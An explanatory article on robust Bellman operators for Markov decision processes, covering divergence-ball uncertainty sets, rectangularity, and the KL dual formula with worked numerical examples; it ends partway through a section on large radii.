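# Robust Bellman operators built on divergence balls and penalties: their dual forms and what they guard against

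## What is a robust Bellman operator, and what problem is it for?

A robust Bellman operator is a rule for scoring actions when the decision-maker does not fully trust the probabilities in the model. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward over time, and to dynamic programming, which solves the same kind of problem by calculation from a model. The ordinary Bellman operator scores an action by its immediate reward plus the average value of the situations it may lead to. The robust version replaces that average with the lowest average that any model close to the original would give. Researchers use it to find ways of acting that still do tolerably well when the world differs somewhat from the model.

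### The ordinary Bellman operator

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s'|s,a) that the next state will be s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For example, the state could be a car's position and the action its direction of movement, or the state could be a patient's health and the action a choice of medication (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

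A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function V gives the expected total discounted reward for following the policy from each starting state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total is at most 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The function Q(s,a) gives the expected total for taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

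The Bellman operator T turns one table of Q-values into another:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), where V(s') is the largest Q(s',a') over all actions a'

and the sum runs over the possible next states s'. Any table of guesses can go in, and the table that comes out has one step of real reward in it. Exactly one table comes out unchanged. This fixed point is the Q-function of the best possible policy, and an agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state of that table acts optimally.

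T has only one fixed point because it is a contraction. If the entries of two tables differ by at most d, then their best entries in each state also differ by at most d, as do any averages of those best entries, and multiplying by γ shrinks the gap to γd. Applying T repeatedly, which is called value iteration, therefore converges to the fixed point from any starting table. With γ = 0.9 and a starting table of zeros, the error is at most 10 at first and less than 0.1 after 44 rounds.

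### How a good policy for one model fails in another

All of this takes P as given. In practice P is an estimate or a simulator, called the nominal model, P0. A policy can be optimal for P0 but perform poorly under a model very close to it.

For example, suppose an agent must choose once between two actions, with no immediate rewards or discounting. Under the nominal model, action A leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. Action B always leads to a state worth 8. The nominal value of A is 9, so the ordinary Bellman operator favours A. But if the true probability of the good outcome is q, A is worth 10q, and B is better whenever q is below 0.8. At q = 0.7, an agent that trusted the model gets 7 on average instead of the 8 it would have got from B.

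Long horizons make the problem worse, because the same error recurs at every step. Consider a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.99. Running it is worth about 91 if it breaks with probability 0.001 at each step, and about 50 if that probability is 0.01. Suppose the owner could trade the machine for a safe income of 0.6 per step, worth 60 in total. The owner should keep the machine under the lower breakdown probability and trade it under the higher one, even though the two probabilities differ by less than one percentage point.

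Three different things can put P0 in the wrong.

Estimation error comes from having too little data. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, complained that practitioners estimated transition probabilities from historical records and then computed the optimal policy as if the estimates were true. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) started from the same concern in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Rare events are the obvious danger. If the machine above has a true breakdown rate of 1 in 100, someone who watches it for 200 steps has about a 13% chance of seeing no breakdowns and so estimating the rate at zero.

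Simulator error is different because more data does not fix it. A robot controller trained in a physics simulator learns the simulator's probabilities, and another million simulated runs bring those no closer to the real robot's. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives this gap as its motivation. In its set-up, the learner can draw as many samples as it likes from P0 but has to perform under some other model nearby.

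A model that was accurate during training can also become inaccurate after deployment, for example when the road ices over or a hospital starts to admit a different mix of patients.

Estimation error and simulator error are both forms of model misspecification, meaning that P0 misdescribes the environment from the start. Any difference between the transitions in training and those in use is an environment shift. The robust Bellman operator handles all of these the same way, because its formula includes how far the real transitions may lie from P0 but not why they differ. The cause still matters when choosing that distance. Statistical theory can suggest how far an estimate from a given number of samples is likely to be from the truth, but samples from a simulator carry no information about how wrong the simulator is. The formula also does not cover everything that might change. Chen and colleagues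 list small changes in the task's objectives among the things that can wreck a policy, but their framework, like that of Shi and colleagues, holds the reward function fixed and lets only the transitions vary.

### Measuring how far apart two models are

"Close to P0" needs a definition. For a given state and action, P0 is one probability distribution over next states and a rival model P is another. The ratio P(s')/P0(s') is 1 wherever the two agree. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to this ratio and averages the result under P0:

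D(P‖P0) = Σ P0(s') f( P(s')/P0(s') )

Different choices of f give the three measures that appear most often in this field.

- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes f(t) = t log t, which gives Σ P(s') log( P(s')/P0(s') ).
- Total variation takes f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which gives ½ Σ |P(s') − P0(s')|, or half the L1 distance. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any one event, so it never exceeds 1.
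- Chi-square divergence takes f(t) = (t − 1)², which gives Σ (P(s') − P0(s'))² / P0(s').

For action A, moving from the nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 makes A and B tie. Between these two distributions, the total variation distance is 0.1, the KL divergence about 0.044 and the chi-square divergence about 0.111. The measures have different scales, so a radius of 0.1 means something different for each. By a standard inequality, twice the square of the total variation is never more than the KL divergence, which is never more than the chi-square divergence. A chi-square ball around P0 therefore always fits inside the KL ball of the same radius.

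A more important difference is that KL and chi-square are infinite whenever P gives positive probability to a next state that P0 rules out, while total variation stays finite. So if our observer of the machine saw no breakdown in 200 steps and estimated the rate as zero, no KL ball around that estimate, however large, contains a model in which the machine can break. This holds when the candidate model is the first argument of the KL divergence, as it is here and in most of the literature. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe sets that put the estimate first, and those sets can include models that allow events absent from the data.

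### The worst case inside the ball

Now fix a radius δ. For each state and action, the uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution whose divergence from P0 is at most δ. The robust value of a policy is the lowest value it can have under any transition model built from these distributions, and the aim is to find the policy whose robust value is highest:

maximise over π the minimum over P in the uncertainty set of V(s) under π and P

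Iyengar describes this max-min objective as a contest in which the decision-maker commits to a policy and an adversary who has seen the policy picks the transitions that hurt it most. The adversary is hypothetical and serves to give a guarantee. If the real transitions lie in the set, the policy earns on average at least its robust value. The guarantee doesn't cover transitions outside the set.

The robust Bellman operator carries out this calculation one step at a time:

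(T_δ Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ inf { Σ P(s') V(s') : D(P‖P0(·|s,a)) ≤ δ }

with V(s') again the largest Q(s',a') over actions. Here "inf", the infimum, is the lowest value that the sum can reach or approach as P ranges over the ball. Mathematicians call this the primal form, because the search is over the distributions themselves. Setting δ to zero leaves P0 as the only candidate and gives back the ordinary operator.

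Most of the useful theory of the ordinary Bellman operator still holds. If two value functions differ by at most d, their averages differ by at most d under every P in the ball, so their worst-case averages do too, and the robust operator is still a contraction with factor γ. It has a single fixed point, robust value iteration converges to it at the same rate, and some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Whether the fixed point solves the max-min problem depends on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary may choose P separately for each state, or for each state and action.

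In the two-action example with a KL ball of radius 0.1, action A has only two possible outcomes, so its ball is a range of values for q. The lowest is about 0.743, which makes A worth about 7.4 in the worst case. Action B leads to its state with certainty, so any other distribution has infinite KL divergence from it, and B keeps its value of 8. The robust operator therefore picks B. At any radius below about 0.044, it would pick A, because A's worst-case value would still be above 8. With total variation, the ball around B also contains distributions that send some probability to the state worth 0, so B loses value as well.

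The infimum is easy to find when there are only two outcomes. With thousands of possible next states, it is an optimisation over thousands of probabilities, and value iteration has to solve one for every state and action in every round. Convex duality reduces each of these problems to an optimisation over one or two numbers.

### Where the idea came from

The max-min treatment of MDPs is older than modern reinforcement learning. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, studied discounted problems with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. They considered a Bayesian version and a game-theoretic version, which had both a pessimistic max-min and an optimistic max-max solution. For the game, they adapted policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Iyengar later pointed out that they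 had not shown that their evaluation step converges or explained how to construct the set of possible models.

The main alternative is still the Bayesian approach, which averages over models instead of guarding against the worst one. Nilim and El Ghaoui objected that it needs a complete prior distribution over transition matrices, which people rarely have.

*Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, 2001) showed that finding the best policy against the worst model is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The problem becomes tractable when the uncertainty set is convex, as divergence balls are. The paper also listed robustness in reinforcement learning among the applications, well before the subject had its present name.

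The operator in its current form dates from the next few years. Iyengar proved the robust Bellman equation and identified rectangularity as the condition that makes it work, in a report later published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* (Iyengar, 2005). Nilim and El Ghaoui contributed the KL sets. They minimised costs, so they took the highest expected cost where others take the lowest expected reward. They argued that the common practice of giving each probability its own interval described statistical uncertainty badly and led to very conservative policies. Their KL version added only a logarithmic factor to the computing time of the ordinary recursion. The journal version, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005), appeared in *Operations Research*.

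Iyengar also ran a small test on random stopping problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the decision-maker either stops and collects a reward or pays to continue. He estimated the transition probabilities from a simulated history and built KL sets around the estimates at various confidence levels. At the 95% level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the estimated model, but its worst case over the set was more than 2.5 times as good. Iyengar called the results preliminary, and the second figure should be discounted somewhat because the robust policy maximises that worst case and so could not have done worse than the ordinary policy. He had generated the true transition matrix himself but did not report how either policy performed under it.

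## Why can the worst case be worked out one step at a time?

The max-min problem evaluates each policy under its worst complete transition model, which specifies a next-state distribution for every state and action. The robust Bellman operator instead finds the worst next-state distribution for each state-action pair separately. The two calculations agree if the uncertainty set is rectangular.

### Separate choices for each state and action

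An uncertainty set of transition models is (s,a)-rectangular if each state and action has its own set U(s,a) of possible next-state distributions, and every way of picking one distribution from each U(s,a) gives a model in the uncertainty set. The name comes from geometry, since in a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the choice of x doesn't limit the choice of y. The divergence balls defined above are rectangular because each ball restricts the next-state distribution for a single state and action. A limit on the total divergence of the whole model would not give a rectangular set, because a large deviation in one state would leave less room for deviation in the others.

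Suppose the agent has committed to a policy π. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats the adversary's side of the problem as an MDP in its own right. The adversary's "actions" are next-state distributions, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. By the ordinary theory, the adversary can do no better than to settle on one distribution for each state and action, and the worst-case value of π satisfies

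V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ inf { Σ P(s') V(s') : P in U(s,a) } ]

The infimum can sit inside the sum over actions because picking a distribution for one action leaves the adversary free to pick any distribution for the others. The agent now chooses π to make the right-hand side as large as possible. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the agent can put all the weight on one action:

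V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ inf { Σ P(s') V(s') : P in U(s,a) } ]

This is the robust Bellman equation. Its solution gives the best guaranteed value from each state, and the maximising actions form a policy that is optimal from every starting state.

### Why value iteration converges

As shown earlier, if two value functions differ by at most d, so do their worst-case averages, and discounting shrinks the gap to γd. The robust operator is therefore a γ-contraction, which gives a stopping rule for value iteration. If a round changes no entry by more than ε(1−γ), the table is within ε of the fixed point, and a policy that picks the best action according to that table loses at most 2εγ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and a largest change of 0.001, the table is within 0.01 of the fixed point and the policy is within 0.18 of the best, on a scale that runs up to 10.

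The contraction argument doesn't use rectangularity, so value iteration converges for any uncertainty set, even when the limit is not the robust value function.

### Fixed and changing adversaries

Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguished two adversaries. One picks the transition probabilities once, after seeing the policy. The other may pick new ones at every step, within the same bounds. The second is at least as strong, because it can always keep the same ones throughout.

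A fixed adversary keeps the process the same over time, which makes it much easier to estimate a confidence set from data. But over a finite horizon, the game against the fixed adversary seemed hard to solve, while the game against a changing one could be solved by a step-by-step recursion. The confidence sets were therefore built for a fixed process and used in the game against a changing adversary. This is conservative, because a changing adversary can do at least as much harm as a fixed one.

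They also proved that the order of play does not affect the value of the game against the changing adversary. The value is the same whether the controller commits to a whole policy first, the adversary commits to all the transitions first, or the two take turns at each step. The robust Bellman equation shows why. The worst distribution for a state and action depends on the values of the next states, not on which action the controller is about to take, so the adversary loses nothing by announcing it in advance.

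In the discounted infinite-horizon problem, the two adversaries also give the same value. With no final date, a state has the same value whenever the process reaches it, so the same distribution is always worst there and the adversary gains nothing by changing it. Over a finite horizon of N steps, a state's value does change as the end approaches, and the changing adversary can gain something, but with discounting the difference between the two values shrinks to zero geometrically as N grows. So a user with a long discounted problem need not decide whether the real transitions are fixed and unknown or drifting within the set, because the same policy is best against both.

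Working out the worst case one step at a time depends on rectangularity. Grand-Clément describes a process with two states in which the agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. The adversary chooses the probability that the next state is the first one, but that probability must be the same from both states. If the adversary can change the probability at each step, it can make the process alternate between the states forever, so that the agent earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the lowest return it can force with a fixed probability is about 5 out of a possible 10.

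### What a shared unknown does

In practice, transitions in different states often depend on a common cause. Suppose a robot works on a ramp whose friction p is unknown and can be anywhere from 0 (ice) to 1 (rubber). The robot is equally likely to start at the top or the bottom. At the top, it slides a crate down. The crate sticks with probability p, which leads to a state worth 0, and otherwise the robot reaches a state worth 1. At the bottom, the robot can stay put, which is worth 0, or try to climb. Climbing leads to a state worth 1 with probability p, and otherwise the robot slips and ends in a state worth −1. There are no immediate rewards and no discounting.

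If the robot tries to climb half the time, the bottom is worth ½(2p − 1) = p − ½ and the top is worth 1 − p. The average of the two is ¼ whatever the friction is, and no policy guarantees more. Low friction hurts the robot at the bottom but helps it at the top, and under this policy the two effects cancel.

A rectangular set drops the link between the two places, so the adversary can put rubber at the top and ice at the bottom. The crate then always sticks and the robot always slips. The best response is to stay put, which guarantees a value of 0. A robot that followed this advice on a real ramp would earn ½(1 − p) on average, which falls to 0 on rubber, so it would give up a guaranteed ¼ to protect itself against a ramp that cannot exist. This caution can accumulate over many steps.

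Grand-Clément uses an abstract version of these payoffs to show that without rectangularity there may be no policy that is best from every starting distribution. A robot that is certain to start at the bottom should stay put, because ice is the only danger there. A robot that might start in either place should climb half the time. The right action at the bottom therefore depends on where else the robot could have started. A Bellman equation cannot represent this dependence because it gives each state only one value.

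If we apply the robust Bellman equation to the ramp anyway, it gives 0, which is the correct value of a different game in which the adversary sees where the robot is before setting the friction. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, separate the two problems. Their static formulation takes the worst case over transition models as a whole. In their game formulation, the controller and nature move simultaneously at every state, and both know the history so far. They derive step-by-step equations for the game without requiring rectangularity, and give a condition under which the game and the static problem have the same value. All the mainstream kinds of rectangular set meet this condition.

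If the uncertainty set is not rectangular, the robust Bellman equation gives the worst-case value over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This larger set includes every model in the original, so the result is never above the true robust value. It is a valid guarantee but may be lower than necessary.

### Looser forms of rectangularity

A set is state-rectangular, or s-rectangular, if the adversary chooses separately for each state but may face restrictions that link the actions within a state. An example is a single allowance of divergence for all the actions available in a state to share. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. The equation becomes

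V(s) = max over π(·|s) of inf over P in U(s) of Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

The infimum is now outside the sum over actions, so each update is a small zero-sum game instead of a separate minimisation for each action. The agent may therefore do better by randomising its choice of action.

One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a choice between two doors. The left door leads to a room worth 1 with probability p, the right door leads there with probability 1 − p, and the agent returns to the doors after each visit. An agent that always picks the same door gets nothing in the worst case. An agent that tosses a coin reaches the good room half the time whatever p is, because the adversary sets p without seeing the coin. With γ = 0.9, tossing a coin is worth about 2.4 out of a possible 4.7. An (s,a)-rectangular set would let the adversary make both doors bad, so the guarantee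 would be 0. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) cites an earlier example in which every optimal policy has to randomise. The agent may need to mix more actions when the adversary has more freedom, but never more than k + 1 if the adversary's options in a state form a set of dimension k.

State-rectangular sets also have to be convex, unlike (s,a)-rectangular sets. Suppose that p can only be 0 or 1 and that the adversary must keep it fixed. The agent should then toss a coin on the first visit, see where the door leads, and take the good door from then on. This policy has a value of about 4.3, and it requires the agent to remember what it saw. If the adversary can change p between visits, remembering doesn't help, and the best policy is again to toss a coin every time. For sets like this one, the fixed and changing adversaries therefore give different values.

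Grand-Clément also proves a converse. If the uncertainty set is closed and convex, and the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor, then the set must be s-rectangular.

The words "every reward function" leave a gap, though, and sets with shared factors fit into it. In an r-rectangular set, each next-state distribution is a mixture of r factors,

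P(s'|s,a) = Σ_i u_i(s,a) w_i(s')

The weights u_i(s,a) are known and fixed, and the adversary chooses each factor w_i from its own set. For example, the factors could be traffic patterns, and the weights could be how much each pattern affects each road. Changing one factor alters the transitions from many states at once, so the set is generally neither (s,a)- nor s-rectangular. In work on problems with very many states, this construction is called d-rectangular when the weights are d known features of the state and action.

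If the reward depends only on the current state and action, as it does throughout this subject's standard set-up, the worst case still separates:

inf Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') = Σ_i u_i(s,a) inf over w_i of Σ w_i(s') V(s')

The worst choice of each factor sends the most weight to low-value states, and it is the same for every state and action that uses the factor, so the conflict on the ramp, where ice hurt the robot in one place and helped it in the other, cannot arise. *Robust Markov Decision Process* contains a proof that the order of play does not matter for such sets. Grand-Clément gives a stronger result, that every policy that depends only on the current state has exactly the same worst-case value as it would if the adversary chose separately for each state and action. Sharing factors therefore does not reduce the pessimism that comes from treating the pairs separately, but it requires only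 r small minimisations per round instead of one for every state and action.

If rewards also depend on the next state, the worst case can no longer be worked out one step at a time, and computing it for a fixed policy is NP-hard even with a single factor.

### Sets with no such structure

For general uncertainty sets, the best policy may depend on the whole history, so a table with one entry per state may not be enough to describe it. Grand-Clément credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with the proof. A proof adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors shows why even evaluating a given policy is hard for these sets.

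Any network of n points joined by one-way links can be turned into a decision problem in which each point is a state, the agent has no choices, and it receives a reward of 1 each time it is at the starting point. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities along the links, provided that the probabilities into each state add up to 1, as well as those out of it. The condition on incoming probabilities ties the states together, which breaks rectangularity. It also keeps the average time between visits to the starting point to at most n steps. Because of discounting, the agent does worst when every gap is exactly n steps long, and the adversary can arrange that only if some route visits every point once and returns to the start. The worst-case value therefore equals 1/(1 − γ^n) exactly when such a route, known as a Hamiltonian cycle, exists. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-hard,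 so computing the worst-case value is too.

The uncertainty set in this proof is convex, so convexity alone does not make robust problems tractable. Bagnell and colleagues' recursion for convex sets takes the worst case separately for each state and action, and its efficiency depends on that separation.

Recent work looks for sets that link the states without running into this barrier. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that even approximately evaluating a policy is NP-hard for non-rectangular sets in general. They study sets that bound the deviation from the nominal model in an L_p norm, a family of distance measures that includes the L1 distance behind total variation. Such a set breaks up into infinitely many (s,a)-rectangular sets, essentially one for each way of dividing the total allowed deviation among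 the states and actions. They use this structure to build algorithms that find a policy's worst case, which did much better than brute-force search in their experiments. Many natural sets are not of this L_p form. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), which concerns long-run average reward instead of discounted reward, points to models whose transitions share parameters, as on the ramp. In general, these models are not even r-rectangular.

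Another approach limits how often the adversary can act. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément reviews, the transitions may depart from the nominal model at most k times along any path. If the state includes the number of departures so far, the worst case can again be worked out one step at a time, and the best policy becomes less conservative once the adversary has used up its k departures. But the agent has to know the count, and an agent that sees only which state came next usually cannot tell whether it was an unlucky draw from the nominal model or a draw from a different one.

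## How does duality reduce the worst case to a search over one number?

With a rectangular set, each round of robust value iteration splits into a separate small problem for every state and action. For a KL ball, the problem is

minimise Σ P(s') V(s') over P, subject to Σ P(s') log( P(s')/P0(s') ) ≤ δ and Σ P(s') = 1

where P0(s') is short for P0(s'|s,a). The problem is convex, because the average is linear in P and the KL ball is a convex set, so a general-purpose solver could handle it. Convex duality gets the same answer from a search over one number, λ.

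### Charging for distance

The method goes back to Lagrange and replaces a constraint with a price. The adversary may now choose any next-state distribution, but it pays λ for each unit of KL divergence above δ and gets λ back for each unit below. A second number, η, enforces the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call the resulting expression the Lagrangian:

L(P, λ, η) = Σ P(s') V(s') + λ( Σ P(s') log( P(s')/P0(s') ) − δ ) − η( Σ P(s') − 1 )

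Because λ cannot be negative, the λ term is zero or less for every distribution in the ball, so L is at most the average value under that distribution. For each λ, the lowest L over all distributions is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case value. The dual problem is to find the λ with the highest bound.

### The worst distribution for a given λ

Hold λ fixed at some positive number. Setting the derivative of L with respect to each P(s') to zero gives

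V(s') + λ( log( P(s')/P0(s') ) + 1 ) − η = 0

and therefore

P(s') = P0(s') exp(−V(s')/λ) exp(η/λ − 1)

The last factor is the same for every next state, so all it can do is scale the probabilities until they add up to 1. It must equal 1/Z(λ), where Z(λ) = E_P0[exp(−V/λ)] is the nominal average of exp(−V(s')/λ). This eliminates η, and the adversary's best choice at price λ is

P_λ(s') = P0(s') exp(−V(s')/λ) / Z(λ)

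Statisticians call this exponential tilting. If one state is worth λ less than another, tilting multiplies its odds relative to the other by e, or about 2.72. A large λ barely changes the nominal probabilities, while a λ close to zero moves almost all the probability to the lowest-valued next states. The tilted probabilities are positive wherever P0 is, so the derivation could ignore the requirement that probabilities not be negative.

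Substituting P_λ back into L removes the distribution altogether. The logarithm of P_λ(s')/P0(s') is −V(s')/λ − log Z(λ), so λ times the KL divergence equals minus the average value under P_λ, minus λ log Z(λ). The two averages cancel and leave −λ log Z(λ) − λδ. The dual form of the worst case is the highest of these bounds:

inf { Σ P(s') V(s') : KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ } = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P0[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ }

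At λ = 0, we define the expression on the right as its limit as λ approaches 0, which is the lowest value among the next states possible under P0.

### Why the two sides are equal

So far, the argument shows only that the right-hand side is no higher than the left. Equality, which is called strong duality, follows from an identity that holds for every P with finite KL divergence from P0:

Σ P(s') V(s') + λ KL(P‖P0) = −λ log Z(λ) + λ KL(P‖P_λ)

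The equation follows from expanding KL(P‖P_λ) with the formula for P_λ. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so P_λ is the unique minimiser on the left.

Suppose that for some λ the tilted distribution P_λ lies on the edge of the ball, so that KL(P_λ‖P0) = δ. Setting P = P_λ in the identity shows that the average value under P_λ is −λ log Z(λ) − λδ, which is the dual bound at that λ. The worst case is at most this average, because P_λ is in the ball, and at least the dual bound, so it equals the bound.

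Such a λ usually exists. As λ falls from very large values towards zero, KL(P_λ‖P0) rises continuously from 0 to log(1/κ), where κ is the nominal probability of the worst next state, so every radius in between matches some λ. For larger radii, λ = 0.

Iyengar instead relied on a general theorem that guarantees strong duality for a convex problem if some candidate satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. The nominal model P0 has a KL divergence of 0 from itself, so it meets this condition whenever δ is positive. With δ = 0, the dual expression still approaches the nominal average as λ grows without limit, but no finite λ attains it unless all the next states have the same value.

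With infinitely many next states, V must also have a light lower tail, meaning that E_P0[exp(−sV)] is finite for some positive s. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) proves the duality under this condition for discrete and continuous distributions, including unbounded ones. Otherwise the worst-case expected value is −∞, however small the ball.

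The logarithm in the KL divergence explains why. Suppose the nominal probability of losing at least x falls only as 1/x³. Raising that probability to a larger ε adds at most 3ε log x to the divergence. The adversary can therefore raise it to δ/(3 log x), which lowers the average by about δx/(3 log x), an amount that grows without limit as x increases. If the tail were exponential, the divergence needed to reach a given ε would grow in proportion to x, so the harm would stay bounded. In the problems here, all values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the condition always holds.

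### Reading the formula in other papers

For papers that minimise costs, replacing V with −C, where C is the cost, gives the mirror image:

sup { Σ P(s') C(s') : KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ } = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λ log E_P0[exp(C/λ)] + λδ }

The worst distribution now tilts towards high costs. Hu and Hong use this convention, with α for the multiplier and η for the radius. Iyengar maximises rewards, with γ for the multiplier and λ for the discount factor. Some intermediate lines of his derivation have exp(v/γ) where they should have exp(−v/γ), but his final formula is correct.

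Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, put the reward version directly into the Bellman operator:

(T_δ Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ sup over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P0[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ }

The algorithm samples next states for every state and action, estimates the nominal model P0 from their frequencies, and applies this update repeatedly. The expectation in the update is under P0, so the algorithm only needs samples from that model, whereas the primal form involves distributions that nobody can sample from.

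### The two-action example

In the earlier example, action A has a 0.9 chance of leading to a state worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of leading to a state worth 0, and the radius is still 0.1. The λ that puts the tilted distribution on the edge of the ball is about 8.81. Tilting leaves the bad state's weight at 0.1, because its value is 0, and reduces the good state's weight from 0.9 to 0.9 × exp(−10/8.81), or about 0.289. Dividing by the total, 0.389, gives probabilities of about 0.257 for the bad state and 0.743 for the good one.

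This is the worst case already found directly from the primal form, with an average value of about 7.43. The dual gives the same value, −8.81 × log(0.389) − 8.81 × 0.1 = 8.31 − 0.88 = 7.43.

For action B, which always leads to a state worth 8, the dual expression is 8 − 0.1λ. This is highest at λ = 0, so the dual also gives B its full value of 8, and B is the better action.

A search over λ that stops early may slightly underestimate an action's worst-case value but never overestimates it, because each λ tried gives a lower bound. For action A, λ = 5 gives 7.03, λ = 10 gives 7.41 and λ = 20 gives 6.74.

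### Finding λ by bisection

For each fixed P, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ. The dual function takes the lowest of all these lines, which makes it concave, so it has a single hill and no other local peaks. Its slope is

KL(P_λ‖P0) − δ

If the slope is positive, the tilted distribution lies outside the ball and λ should go up; if the slope is negative, the distribution lies inside and λ should come down.

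The search also needs an upper limit. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest next-state values, KL(P_λ‖P0) is at most R/λ, so the best λ is at most R/δ, which is 100 for action A. Bisection tests the midpoint of the range, keeps the half that must contain the best λ, and repeats. For A, the slope is negative at 50, 25 and 12.5 and positive at 6.25, so the best λ lies between 6.25 and 12.5, and further halvings narrow the range around 8.81. By Iyengar's formula, 17 halvings are enough to get the worst-case value of A to within 0.001.

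Each halving requires one pass over the possible next states to compute Z(λ) and the slope. With λ = 0.01 and values near 10, exp(−V/λ) is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and its logarithm is then undefined. Subtracting the lowest value from V before taking exponentials, and adding it back at the end, avoids this problem.

According to Nilim and El Ghaoui, one such update takes on the order of n log(v_max/ε) operations, where n is the number of states, v_max is an upper bound on the value function and ε is the required accuracy. An ordinary average takes on the order of n operations, so robustness adds the logarithmic factor. Errors in the individual updates add up, so a problem with N steps needs an accuracy of ε/N in each update to keep the total error within ε. The computation takes log(N/ε) times as long as ordinary dynamic programming. In the infinite-horizon problem with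 discount factor γ, each update needs an accuracy of (1−γ)ε/(2γ), and robustness multiplies the computation time by a factor of log(1/ε).

From these figures, Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". That is a fair description of how computing time grows with accuracy, since making the answer 1,000 times more accurate adds only about ten halvings per update. But a single update still takes well over ten times as long as one plain average, because it requires seventeen passes with exponentials.

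The search is necessary because there is no formula for the best λ. Shi and Chi (2022) point out in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* that the robust value function has no closed form and is highly nonlinear in the transition probabilities, whereas the ordinary value function is linear in them.

The best λ also changes from one update to the next. In the breakable machine example, with γ = 0.99, a nominal breakdown probability of 0.001 and a KL radius of 0.01, the worst breakdown probability is about 0.0082 in every round, but the λ that produces it is proportional to the value of a working machine. Starting from a table of zeros, λ rises from about 0.5 in the second round to about 26 eventually. Keeping λ fixed would define a different operator, which penalises divergence instead of limiting it.

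The machine's robust value is about 55, compared with 91 under the nominal model, so an owner who followed the robust operator would trade the machine for the safe income worth 60.

### Small balls

When δ is small, the best λ is large, and the dual expression has a simple approximation. Let m and σ² be the mean and variance of the next-state value under P0. For large λ,

−λ log E_P0[exp(−V/λ)] ≈ m − σ²/(2λ)

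The dual problem then becomes maximising m − σ²/(2λ) − λδ, which has its peak at λ = σ/√(2δ). The worst case is therefore approximately

m − √(2δσ²)

A robust update with a small ball acts like an ordinary update with a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the next-state value. The penalty grows with the square root of the radius, so it rises fastest when the radius is near zero, and quadrupling the radius only doubles it.

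Hu and Hong show that the formula is exact when the nominal distribution of the value is normal. The worst distribution is then also normal, with the same variance and a shifted mean. For other distributions, the error depends on the shape. Action A has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, and this is how its worst case changes with the radius:

| Radius δ | Worst probability of the bad state | Best λ | Exact worst case | Approximation |
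|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 23.7 | 8.55 | 8.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 8.81 | 7.43 | 7.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 4.59 | 5.05 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.689 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 4.76 |
| 2 | 0.951 | 1.94 | 0.49 | 3.00 |
| 2.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.56 |

The approximation is too optimistic here because A's risk is a rare, large loss, and the mean and variance don't capture that asymmetry. It is too pessimistic for an action C that reaches the state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and the state worth 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1, the approximation gives −0.34, which is lower than any possible outcome, while the exact worst case is about 0.01.

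The table also shows that a small increase in the radius δ lowers the worst case by about λ times the increase. At δ = 0.1, for example, adding 0.01 to the radius lowers action A's worst case by about 0.09.

### Large balls

The radius δ also bounds a tail probability. Let v be the robust value of the next state, and suppose the best multiplier λ is positive. Then under the nominal model, the chance of reaching a next state worth v or less is at most e^(−δ). This holds because exp((v − V)/λ) is at least 1 when V is at or below v and positive otherwise, so its nominal average is at least the nominal probability that V is at or below v. Substituting v = −λ log Z(λ) − λδ shows that this average equals e^(−δ).

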